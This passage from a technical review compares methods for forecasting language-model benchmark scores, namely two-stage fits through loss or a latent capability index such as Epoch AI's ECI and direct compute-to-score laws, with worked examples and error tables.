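ARC-Easy shows a more basic problem: the ladder led to the wrong irreducible loss. The fitted value of E was 0.56. The forecast loss for the 7B model was about 0.61, which was 13% too high, so the actual loss was about 0.53, below the minimum possible under the formula. At a loss of 0.56, the second-stage curve gives an accuracy of 79%, but the model scored about 85%, so no amount of compute in the formula could have produced a high enough forecast. Even given the model's actual loss, the second stage would have predicted an accuracy about 4 points too low.

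A larger ladder makes such mistakes less likely. When Bhagia and colleagues cut the ladder's compute from 3.2% of the 7B model's to 0.1%, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. Adding larger models to the ladder reduced errors more reliably than training the same models for longer. Errors were also larger when they used the original ladder, with only 0.45% of the target's compute, to predict a model with 32 billion parameters.

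### FLP: general loss and a straight line

Chen, Huang and colleagues call their method FLP, for FLOP to loss to performance. It differs from Bhagia and colleagues' method in both stages. The first stage predicts a single loss for all benchmarks, measured on validation text that covers mathematics, code, scientific papers, Wikipedia and general web pages. It models this loss as a power law in compute with no irreducible loss term.

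The second stage is a straight line from that loss to the score:

P = w₀ + w₁L

The researchers fit the line separately for each benchmark, using only checkpoints that score at least 5 points above chance. This avoids modeling the flat stretch where small models score near chance. The line therefore gives meaningless scores for weak models, but that doesn't matter if the purpose is to predict strong ones.

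FLP predicted the scores of models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on six benchmarks, three of which require the model to write an answer. The relative errors were within 5% for the 7B model and 10% for the 13B model. These extrapolations were short, to about 5 and 10 times the compute of the largest model used in the fit. The 13B model also had about half as many training tokens per parameter as the rest of the series. A first stage based on compute alone cannot account for that difference, which may be one reason the 13B errors were larger.

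A straight line is risky for longer extrapolations because the logistic curve bends. In the invented example above, a line through the medium and large models gives 65% for the target, instead of 74%. Past the midpoint, the line would eventually overestimate the score, because it keeps rising while the curve levels off.

The first stage predicts loss, so it can use models that score at chance, but the second stage needs some that score above chance, which limits the whole approach. Chen, Huang and colleagues found that all their small models scored at chance on MMLU, so they used checkpoints of the 7B model to predict the 13B model's score, with a relative error of 3.5%. Bhagia and colleagues had the same problem when they switched MMLU to its standard format, where the model picks a letter. They had to use checkpoints from the first half of the 7B target's own training and the first quarter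 of the 13B target's. Their forecasts were then within 0.4 points of the actual scores, but a developer who does this has already paid for much of the training run.

### Which loss to use

In Bhagia and colleagues' results, the general C4 loss had a lower mean error than task loss for both targets, mainly because it avoided the large misses on the two ARC benchmarks. They still recommend task loss, which measures the model on the benchmark itself and did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, the two benchmarks with enough questions for a reliable comparison. They also suspect that C4 happens to resemble some of the benchmarks, and expect it to be a worse guide to tasks in other domains. Results from eight benchmarks and two closely related targets aren't enough to settle which loss is the better choice.

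General loss has a clearer weakness when the mix of training data changes. More code in the training data can lower the loss on code and raise it on ordinary text, so the average stays the same while the model's abilities shift. Chen, Huang and colleagues therefore built a variant that predicts a separate loss for each domain and feeds these losses into a small neural network. It beat plain FLP when the share of code varied, with errors under 10% on most benchmarks. It did worse than plain FLP when the mix was fixed, because the separate losses moved together, which added little information and more chances for error. Hu and colleagues give their network the model's loss on individual tokens, since they consider an average too crude to predict every task.

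Bhagia and colleagues also tried a loss that compares all the answer options, because the wrong answers affect accuracy but not task loss. When given its actual value for the target model, this loss predicted accuracy slightly better than task loss did. But its values fall in a narrow range. On PIQA, which has two options per question, a value of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to 83% accuracy. Tiny errors in the first stage therefore became large ones in the second, and the mean error of the full forecast was about 5 points. A good intermediate quantity has to be predictable from compute as well as closely tied to the score.

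### The artificial point at zero loss

The ladder often contains no models near the top of the logistic curve, so the data barely constrain the ceiling. Bhagia and colleagues therefore add an invented data point with a loss of 0 and an accuracy of 100%. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* does the same. The point is correct by definition, since a model with zero loss gives every right answer a probability of 1. It keeps the fit from settling on an absurd ceiling when the data are noisy.

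But the irreducible loss keeps real models' losses well above zero, so the artificial point fixes the curve's far end but does little to constrain its shape at the losses large models reach. On OpenBookQA, Bhagia and colleagues' logistic curve rises to 100%, but their fitted irreducible loss is 1.20, where the curve gives only about 50%. The chained forecast therefore can't exceed about 50%.

### When the model has to write the answer

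On many newer benchmarks, the model writes out a solution and there are no options to rank. The final answer may be a single number, and its probability is weak evidence of whether the model can do the reasoning that leads to it. A common substitute is the probability the model assigns to a complete, correct solution that it did not write.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested this on 128 problems each from GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition mathematics). They used the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The score was pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They fitted

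−log(pass-at-k) = ξ + K[−log(G)]^κ

where G is the average probability of the reference solutions, and ξ, K and κ are constants that depend on k. The fitted constants hardly changed even when the largest model in the fit had about 100,000 times less compute than the target. With compute as the input, the constants settled only when the fit included models within a factor of roughly 30 to 300. The forecasts themselves were no more accurate overall, however. The formula is also only a second stage, so a developer who wants a forecast before training must first predict G.

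*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) introduces rBridge, which measures a small model's loss on a reasoning trace written by a leading model. Because some tokens in a solution are more informative than others, rBridge gives more weight to those on which the leading model was more confident.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) computes 80 such measures from one reading of an expert's solution. They include how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five guesses, and how uncertain the model is at each step. The researchers ranked 18 models on six hard benchmarks, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science. On benchmarks held out from the learning, a learned combination of the measures had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the true scores, compared with 0.36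 for general loss and 0.33 for rBridge. The best single measure they could pick without seeing the held-out benchmarks reached 0.54, so much of the gain came from combining measures.

Forecasting a score is harder than ranking finished models, and there is less evidence on it. Patel and colleagues fitted curves to early checkpoints of one 7-billion-parameter model and predicted its accuracy after about 18 times as much training. Predictions from their measures had a mean error of 2.4 points over ten benchmarks, compared with 5.9 for predictions from general loss. But the benchmarks were ordinary multiple-choice tests, and all the checkpoints came from a single training run. Patel and colleagues did not test whether the method can forecast accuracy on the hard reasoning tasks that motivated it.

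van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, keep accuracy as the quantity to predict and make the benchmark easier instead. They show the model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words, so that even small models score above zero. Above a minimum score, their formula is a logistic curve in

β₁C + β₂H + β₃

where C is the logarithm of compute or model size and H is the amount of help. They fit it to small models at many levels of help and then set H to zero for the large model. Using only models with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, they predicted the GSM8K score of a model with 1,000 times as much compute to within 3 points of its actual 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same models missed by 13 points.

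Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 to 4.3 points. The main comparison covers only cases in which some models in a family score zero and others do not, where hints should help most. The method also needs worked solutions or a stronger model, so it is harder to apply to a benchmark that no existing model or available expert can solve.

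## Two stages through an estimated general capability

Forecasting through loss suits a developer with its own model ladder, but it is hard to apply to models from several companies. Developers of leading commercial models rarely publish a loss, and the losses they do publish are measured on different texts with different tokenizers. But benchmark scores are public for hundreds of models. A forecaster can use them to estimate each model's latent capability, extrapolate it, and convert the result back into scores.

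The two-stage method works only if a few underlying abilities account for most of the differences between models. The main evidence is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

### Observational scaling laws

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto studied 77 models that had only been pretrained. The models came from 21 families. A family is a series, such as Llama 2, in which one developer trains several sizes with a similar recipe. The researchers built a table with a row for each model and a column for each of eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval. Fewer than 1% of the entries were missing, and they estimated these from the rest of the table.

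They then applied principal component analysis, which summarizes many columns with a few. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In this table, the first component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three together explained about 97%.

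All the weights in the first component are positive, so it is a kind of weighted average score. The weights come from the data and are far from equal. GSM8K has a weight of 0.55, while TruthfulQA, a test of resisting common misconceptions, has only 0.08. The second component contrasts mathematics and programming with commonsense tests such as HellaSwag, and the third mostly reflects programming.

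The forecast then takes two formulas. In the first, each component p rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

p = u log C + v

Here u and v differ from family to family. In the second, a logistic curve turns the three components into a score on a new task:

score = h · logistic(β₁p₁ + β₂p₂ + β₃p₃ + β₀), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The constants h and β depend on the task but not on the family, so families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. Ten times the compute raised the first component by 0.52 in the Llama 2 family, but by only 0.13 in OPT, an older family from Meta.

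To put all model families on one scale, Ruan and colleagues convert a model's capability into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. For the first component alone, the fitted lines are 0.52x − 0.92 for Llama 2 and 0.13x − 0.41 for OPT, where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP. An OPT model trained with 10²³ FLOP has x = 2 and a first component of −0.15. The Llama 2 line reaches −0.15 at x = 1.48, or about 3 × 10²² FLOP, so the OPT model used about three times as much compute for the same capability.

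The straight lines have an R² (the share of variance a fit explains) above 0.9 in every family shown. These high values are weaker evidence than they seem, because many families contain only a few models. Llama 2 has three, and any fairly steady rise across three points gives a high R².

The researchers tested the second formula by fitting it to the 47 models with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model and predicting the scores of the other 30. They chose four tasks where earlier work had found sudden jumps. For the two arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter of that level and removed GSM8K from the benchmark scores, because the predictions would otherwise have been too easy. The table gives the root-mean-square errors in percentage points, converted from the published squared errors.

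| Task | Predicted from compute | Predicted from capability |
|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

Capability was a much better predictor than compute, but the comparison is uneven. The compute forecast used a single curve for all families, even though they differ in efficiency. The capability forecast used the large models' own scores on the other benchmarks, which nobody has before training a model. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is mainly suited to analyzing existing models. Pimpale and colleagues point out that a forecaster has to test some models from a new family before the method can predict anything about it.

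Two of the tests predicted average scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, which each combine a range of tasks for AI agents. The researchers held out the top tenth of models on each, including GPT-4 on both and Claude 2 on AgentBench. The error was about 1.5 points on AgentBench and about 6 points on AgentBoard. These are good results for such different tasks, but they are based on very few models. The researchers also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1. They report accurate predictions, though these again used the new models' benchmark scores as input.

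### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis needs a nearly complete table, which is hard to obtain over a long period. Developers stop running old benchmarks once models get almost everything right, and nobody goes back to test old models on every new benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI bases its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on the paper's method for linking these scores.

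The method assumes that each model has one capability and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

This is the logistic curve with a floor of 0, a ceiling of 1 and the difficulty as its midpoint, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The formula comes from item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who took different exams.

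None of the three quantities is known beforehand, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together. They started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them to minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large values. The data don't include compute or release dates.

The solution is not unique without further conditions. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. So does doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes. The researchers therefore fixed the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

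Missing scores drop out of the sum. Suppose an old model has scores on benchmarks A and B, and a new one has scores on B and C. Their results on B show how far apart the two models are in capability, which helps show how much harder C is than A. With enough such overlaps, the fit can compare models that have no benchmark in common.

This treatment can mislead if scores are not missing at random. For example, a developer that publishes only its best results makes its model look more capable than it is. Epoch AI therefore adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which appear whether they are high or low.

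The current version covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it corrects scores for chance and known benchmark errors, and uses each model's best score across settings such as the amount of thinking. It also replaces the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which produces a range of plausible values for each quantity. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the noise level varies by benchmark and shrinks as the expected score approaches 0 or 100%. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI value.

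### From one capability value to an average score

Epoch AI gives two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. The example below adds an invented older benchmark with a difficulty of 120 and a slope of 0.15. For a model with a capability of 150, the expected score on ARC-AGI is

logistic(0.21 × (150 − 145.4)) = logistic(0.966) = 72.4%

The same calculation for the other benchmarks and two other capability values gives:

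| Capability | WeirdML | ARC-AGI | Older benchmark | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 49.2% | 47.9% | 97.7% | 64.9% |
| 150 | 59.1% | 72.4% | 98.9% | 76.8% |
| 155 | 68.3% | 88.2% | 99.5% | 85.3% |

An error in the forecast capability, like an error in a forecast loss, does not cancel out when scores are averaged across benchmarks. If the forecast capability is 150 and the true value is 145, the forecast average score is 12 points too high.

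The older benchmark contributes almost nothing to the change in the average, and it is equally uninformative in reverse. Solving the formula for capability gives

capability = difficulty + ln(s / (1 − s)) / slope

where s is the score. Suppose the model with a capability of 150 scores one point lower or higher than expected. On ARC-AGI, the implied capability ranges from 149.8 to 150.2. On the older benchmark, a score of 97.9% implies a capability of 146 and a score of 99.9% implies 166. A few badly written questions could account for the whole difference.

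Very hard benchmarks have the same problem at the other end of the curve. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most of the available scores on them are close to zero. If so, a forecast of an average that includes such benchmarks would be too low.

Benchmark designers have to trade sensitivity against range. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of similar difficulty make a benchmark very sensitive, but only over a narrow range of capability. Questions of varied difficulty cover a wider range, but there are fewer at each level, so the results are noisier. The expected score on ARC-AGI rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points, while the same rise on WeirdML takes about 35.

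To forecast a future model's average score from the table, the forecaster needs a trend in capability. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI value rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. Starting from an ECI of 150, the faster trend gives 164 after a year and an average of 93% on the three benchmarks. The slower trend gives 156 and an average of 87%.

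Extrapolating a straight line in capability also depends on the assumed shape of the benchmark curves. If we stretched the upper part of the capability scale and redrew every benchmark's curve to match, all the predicted scores would stay the same, but a straight trend in capability would bend. A steady rise in the index therefore results partly from using logistic curves.

### How far one number goes

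A single capability value predicts most scores reasonably well. In the data of Ho and colleagues, the fitted scores explained on average 71% of the variance in actual scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. But the formula was fitted to these same scores, so it could predict the scores of new models less accurately.

The errors also vary by model family. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. If an average contained many programming benchmarks, the errors for a Claude model would add up instead of canceling, and its forecast would be too low.

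One remedy is to estimate capability separately for each field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimates the models' capabilities from, for example, mathematics benchmarks alone. A model could have a value of 160 for mathematics and 155 overall. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so the cybersecurity version adds 34 and starts from a new joint fit.

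### Six pathways tested on past models

A forecast can predict capability from either compute or release date. Compute is the more obvious cause, but training methods also improve. Ho and colleagues estimated from three Llama families that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units on their original scale. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on that scale, a gap that would take about 500 times the compute if nothing else changed. The leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, and the researchers attribute roughly 0.3 of that to better algorithms, though this estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5. A forecast that extends one family's compute trend leaves out the gain from better algorithms, while a trend over release dates includes it.

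Pimpale and colleagues compared predictions from compute with predictions from release date, using 38 models and six benchmarks from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public comparison of models whose weights anyone can download. From each, they predicted scores directly, through the first principal component of the benchmark scores, and through Elo. Elo is a rating system from chess, and the ratings here come from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer.

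There are six pathways. The direct ones fit a logistic curve from compute or date to the score. The others fit a straight line from compute or date to the component or rating, then a logistic curve from that to the score. The researchers wanted to predict how the best models would perform, so they fitted the direct curves and the straight lines only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model, or no model with less compute, had outperformed. They fitted the second-stage curves to all models. For models trained on unusually large amounts of data, they adjusted compute to the least amount that would have reached the same loss.

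To test the methods, they sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, then fitted it to the first three and predicted the fourth. In this procedure, called an expanding-window backtest, each prediction uses only past results, as a real forecast would.

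They first tested the link to scores alone, giving each method the later models' actual components, ratings, compute or dates. When calculating the first component, they left out the benchmark they were predicting. The errors are root-mean-square errors over all models:

| Known quantity | Error in the score |
|---|---|
| First component | 6.8 points |
| Elo | 8.0 points |
| Compute | 10.2 points |
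| Release date | 14.6 points |

The second test covered the whole path from compute or date to score, and counted only errors on frontier models:

| Path to the score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through Elo | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through the first component | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Adding a capability stage reduced the error in three of the four comparisons. When forecasting from release date, using the first component as the intermediate stage cut the error by about a third. When forecasting from compute, the first component helped slightly, but Elo made the forecast much worse. Elo predicted scores well when the researchers knew its actual value, so the added error probably comes from predicting Elo from compute.

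Release date was the worst predictor in the first test but part of the best path in the second. The tests cover different models, which may explain the reversal. Companies release weak and strong models on the same day, so release date is a poor guide to how capable an arbitrary model is, but the best available model improves fairly steadily over time.

These results are only tentative support for a capability stage. The number of frontier models is small, and Pimpale and colleagues warn that the errors in the second table are noisy. For example, the gap of 1.3 points between the component and Elo could easily be due to chance. The errors are also for individual benchmarks, so they don't show how accurately each path would predict the average of all six.

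The first component stops distinguishing models once they approach the maximum on all the benchmarks behind it, whereas Elo has no maximum. But an Elo rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool, which keeps changing. The researchers used release date and Elo to forecast agents' scores because nearly all leading models had an Elo rating, while many lacked the benchmark results needed to calculate the component.

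### Family effects and several skills

Ruan and colleagues treat each family's line as a separate fit, which is difficult when a family has only two or three models. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, estimate all families together. They describe each model by several skills:

skill = family effect + β₁ log N + β₂ log D + β₃ (log N)(log D)

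As before, N is parameters and D is tokens. The family effect captures differences in recipe that shift all of a family's models up or down. The researchers assume that these effects follow a bell curve across families, which keeps a family with few models from getting an extreme value on thin evidence. The expected score on a benchmark is then

f + (1 − f) · logistic(weighted sum of skills + constant)

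where f is the score from guessing.

They fitted this to 285 models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks, counting a model's fine-tuned version as a separate family. Four skills scored best on a standard criterion that weighs accuracy against complexity. To give the skills a clear meaning, they tied each to one benchmark: mathematics to MATH, instruction following to IFEval, common sense to HellaSwag, and logical reasoning to BIG-Bench Hard.

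The skills responded differently to model size and training data:

| Skill | Effect of parameters (β₁) | Effect of tokens (β₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Instruction following | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Common sense | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.66 | 0.45 |

Two models with equal compute can therefore have different averages, depending on how their developers split the compute between parameters and training tokens and on which benchmarks are in the set. Under the formula, the best split of about 6.4 × 10²² FLOP is 0.7 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens for mathematics, but 71 billion parameters and 0.15 trillion tokens for common sense. Both splits lie at the limits the researchers set on the number of tokens, so they show the direction of the difference more reliably than its size.

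The method also gives a 95% interval for each forecast. Cai and colleagues withheld models such as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2 and predicted their scores from smaller models in the same family and models from other families. Nearly all the actual scores fell within the intervals. The intervals were narrow on most benchmarks but wide on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MuSR (long reasoning puzzles), where scores do not rise steadily with model size.

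The formula assumes that every family gets the same return on extra parameters and tokens, which conflicts with the earlier finding by Ruan and colleagues that returns on compute differed fourfold between Llama 2 and OPT. Part of that difference may come from their measure, the first component, which is a sum of raw scores. Weak models such as OPT are on the flat lower part of many benchmarks' curves, where a gain in ability hardly raises the score. Cai and colleagues suggest letting returns vary by family in future work.

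### Scaling laws for individual questions

The ECI treats each benchmark as a single item, so its results depend on how designers group questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Fitting individual questions avoids this, but many developers publish only total scores.

Truong, Tu and colleagues had the answers to individual questions for *Item Response Scaling Laws*. They used 6,612 checkpoints of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 different mixtures of text, and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. Their first stage is a straight line from the logarithm of compute to ability. The second gives each question its own difficulty and slope, and predicts the benchmark score as the average over questions:

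score = (1/n) Σ logistic(slopeⱼ × (ability − difficultyⱼ))

The researchers used the probability that a model gave to the correct option, rather than just whether it answered correctly. Like task loss, this probability is more informative than accuracy for small models.

They estimated the questions' properties from five of the text mixtures. For the other 20, they then needed only 50 questions per benchmark to estimate each checkpoint's ability, choosing each question based on the previous answers. They wanted to predict which mixture in each pair would give the better billion-parameter model.

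On MMLU and the two ARC benchmarks, Truong and colleagues' method did as well as a conventional two-stage fit based on the same kind of probabilities. It did better than the conventional methods on four others, including PIQA and OpenBookQA. On BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, they found no useful trend. They attribute this to the questions in these benchmarks being too similar in difficulty for a small selection to separate models well. Bhagia and colleagues, who forecast through task loss, found HellaSwag among the easier benchmarks to predict, so a benchmark that is easy to forecast through one intermediate quantity may not be easy through another.

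An ability estimate from one benchmark can also predict scores on another that tests the same ability. The researchers used results on ARC-Easy to predict how scores on ARC-Challenge would rise with compute. They still needed existing models' answers to the ARC-Challenge questions to estimate how difficult those questions were. The method therefore reduces the testing needed on established benchmarks but cannot forecast scores on a benchmark with no existing results.

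### Whether the first component measures ability

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the first principal component lacks construct validity because it is largely a proxy for model size. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so benchmarks would correlate even if the skills behind them had nothing else in common, and the analysis would combine those skills into one "general capability."

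Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but cautioned that the correlations depend partly on the range of models tested, because capability rises with compute and release date. Comparing only the latest large models could give much lower correlations.

But model size alone doesn't explain the pattern. Kearns found an average correlation of 0.64 between 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, and 0.48 after removing the effect of parameter count. In his main example of a conventional factor analysis, a method related to principal components, parameter count explained about 47% of the variance in the dominant factor. The rest could reflect a real general ability, but also other aspects of scale, such as the amount of training data.

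Kearns's alternative has several skills that depend only partly on model size, and it allows for measurement error in each score. When the formula included model size, no single factor dominated, and the three largest explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the variance the subtasks shared. To compare this method's predictions with those of principal components, he left out one subtask at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, fitted the link between those capabilities and the missing subtask using the lowest 80% of its scores, and predicted the top 20%.

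The average squared error, on a log-odds scale, was 1.16 for his method, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for model size alone. His method's advantage over principal components was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single subtask. The much larger gap between principal components and model size is more relevant to the objection, because if the components were only a substitute for size, they could not have predicted scores so much better than size itself.

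A close link between the component and scale is also less of a defect for forecasting than for psychology. Ruan and colleagues expect such a link, because they present their components as a substitute measure of scale that works across model families. A forecaster needs the relationship between the component and the scores to hold for future models, whatever the component represents. The objection matters more when someone interprets the component as intelligence, or assumes that a higher value means better performance on work unlike any of the benchmarks.

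The relationship could still break down. If developers train on material that resembles the benchmarks, many scores rise together, and so does the estimated capability. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, two models with the same ECI could differ in practice. Kearns also doubts that released models form a stable population, because companies may withhold those that test badly and the mix of models changes quickly. Weights estimated from one year's models may not suit the next year's. Pimpale and colleagues address part of this concern in their backtests. They calculated the first component's weights only from models available at the time, and the component still predicted later models' scores better than Elo, compute or release date did.

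## The direct alternative: from compute to score in one step

In a direct fit, the forecaster fits a curve straight to the small models' compute and scores. This avoids the need for an intermediate quantity, such as loss or latent capability, that is both predictable and closely tied to the score.

In an early example of the direct approach, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval by extrapolating a power law for the average logarithm of the pass rate from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple make the fullest case for this approach. They argue that a second stage can compound errors, and that their direct fits beat two-stage fits on the same models. A direct fit also doesn't require choosing a loss for tasks on which the model writes its own answer.

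### The formula

For models with the same token-to-parameter ratio, the proposed law is

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is the chance-corrected score, C is training compute and log is the natural logarithm. The positive constants A and α differ from benchmark to benchmark. The left side is 0 for a perfect score and grows without limit as the score falls toward chance. The law therefore treats −log Q much like the reducible part of a loss, which shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in compute. Solving for the score gives

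Q = exp(−A / C^α)

Krajewski and colleagues first considered a power law for accuracy itself. Under that formula, each tenfold increase in compute adds less accuracy than the one before, but on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag the gains first grow and then shrink.

Taking the logarithm of compute produces this S-shape. If u stands for A/C^α, the slope of the score against log C is αu·e^(−u). As compute rises, u falls and e^(−u) rises. Their product is greatest when u = 1, so the curve is steepest at a corrected score of 1/e, or about 37%. This is a Gompertz curve. Unlike a logistic curve, which is symmetric around its midpoint, it takes longer to approach its ceiling than to leave its floor.

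The formula starts at zero, so it needs chance-corrected scores on multiple-choice tests. The chance level the researchers measured with tiny models can differ from the theoretical one. On ARC-Easy, they measured 29.2%, whereas guessing among four options would give 25%.

The formula also has no irreducible term, because an ideal model could answer every benchmark question correctly if the answer key has no mistakes.

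### A worked prediction

For ARC-Easy, the published coefficients correspond to α ≈ 0.184 and A ≈ 4,890. (The column headings in the published table appear to be wrong. The numbers give sensible scores only if the column headed "A" contains e^(−α) and the one headed "alpha" contains log A.) The largest model used 3.77 × 10²² FLOP, so the calculation is:

C^α ≈ 14,200

−log Q = 4,890 / 14,200 ≈ 0.344

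Q = e^(−0.344) ≈ 0.709

accuracy = 0.292 + (1 − 0.292) × 0.709 ≈ 79.4%

The same steps give the rest of the curve:

| Compute (FLOP) | A / C^α | Corrected score | Accuracy | Gain from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2.39 | 0.09 | 35.7% | |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.57 | 0.21 | 44.0% | 8.3 points |
| 10²⁰ | 1.03 | 0.36 | 54.6% | 10.6 points |
| 10²¹ | 0.67 | 0.51 | 65.4% | 10.8 points |
| 10²² | 0.44 | 0.64 | 74.8% | 9.4 points |
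| 10²³ | 0.29 | 0.75 | 82.3% | 7.5 points |

These coefficients come from a fit to all the runs, including the largest, so the example illustrates the formula and does not test it.

### The experiment

Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. The training text was 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematical reasoning. They tested the models on twelve benchmarks, including multiple-choice questions, factual questions with short written answers, school mathematics and programming.

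For the main test, Krajewski and colleagues used models with 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted the law to runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, they give the same model size, amount of data and extrapolation factor, and call the formula a "two-parameter scaling law".

They compared it with a more flexible direct fit, the broken power law that Caballero and colleagues proposed in 2023:

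Q = a + bC^(−c₀) · [1 + (C/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

On logarithmic axes, the part after a is two straight lines joined by a smooth bend. The slope is −c₀ well below the compute level d and −(c₀ + c₁) well above it. The constant f sets how gradual the bend is. With six constants, the curve can take many more shapes than the two-constant law.

The table gives the mean absolute errors on the held-out models, in percentage points. The third column of errors is for a version of the two-constant law with a fitted ceiling.

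| Benchmark | Two-constant law | Broken power law | Two-constant law plus ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 1.9 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| SciQ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| HellaSwag | 3.0 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Winogrande | 1.2 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| WebQS | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| TriviaQA | 2.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| LAMBADA | 2.6 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K | 5.6 | 8.1 | 6.4 |
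| HumanEval | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| LBPP | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Mean error | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The two-constant law had a slightly lower mean error than the broken power law, but each was better on six benchmarks. The broken power law had the higher mean error because its worst misses were larger. Its extra parameters can also produce absurd predictions far from the data. When the researchers fitted it to all the runs, the curve for GSM8K had a ceiling of 152%.

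GSM8K was the hardest benchmark to predict with either formula, probably because scores on it rise steeply. According to the two-constant law, the score rises from about 16% at 10²¹ FLOP to 46% at 10²² FLOP. On such a steep curve, a small error in the exponent moves the forecast by several points.

An average miss of 2 points is good, but the test was fairly easy. The published list of runs has ten held-out models with 20 tokens per parameter, and three of them are repeats of the largest. Four of the ten used only about 1.2 to 2 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit.

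The small runs also took a lot of compute. The runs available for the fit used about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP in total, nearly 90% of the compute of the largest target. By comparison, the ladder that Bhagia and colleagues used for their two-stage forecasts took less than 1% of the compute of their two targets. But when Krajewski and colleagues repeated their test with lower caps on the compute of the runs in the fit, the errors of the two-constant law stayed fairly low on most benchmarks.

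### When perfect scores are out of reach

Real benchmarks contain ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, so even an ideal model may score below 100%. Krajewski and colleagues therefore also tried

−log Q = A / C^α + E

which puts the ceiling at e^(−E). The fitted ceiling was 0.90 on PIQA, 0.91 on HellaSwag and 0.95 on LAMBADA, and the forecasts for all three improved. The error on HellaSwag fell from 3.0 to 0.8 points. On seven other benchmarks, the fit left the ceiling at 1.

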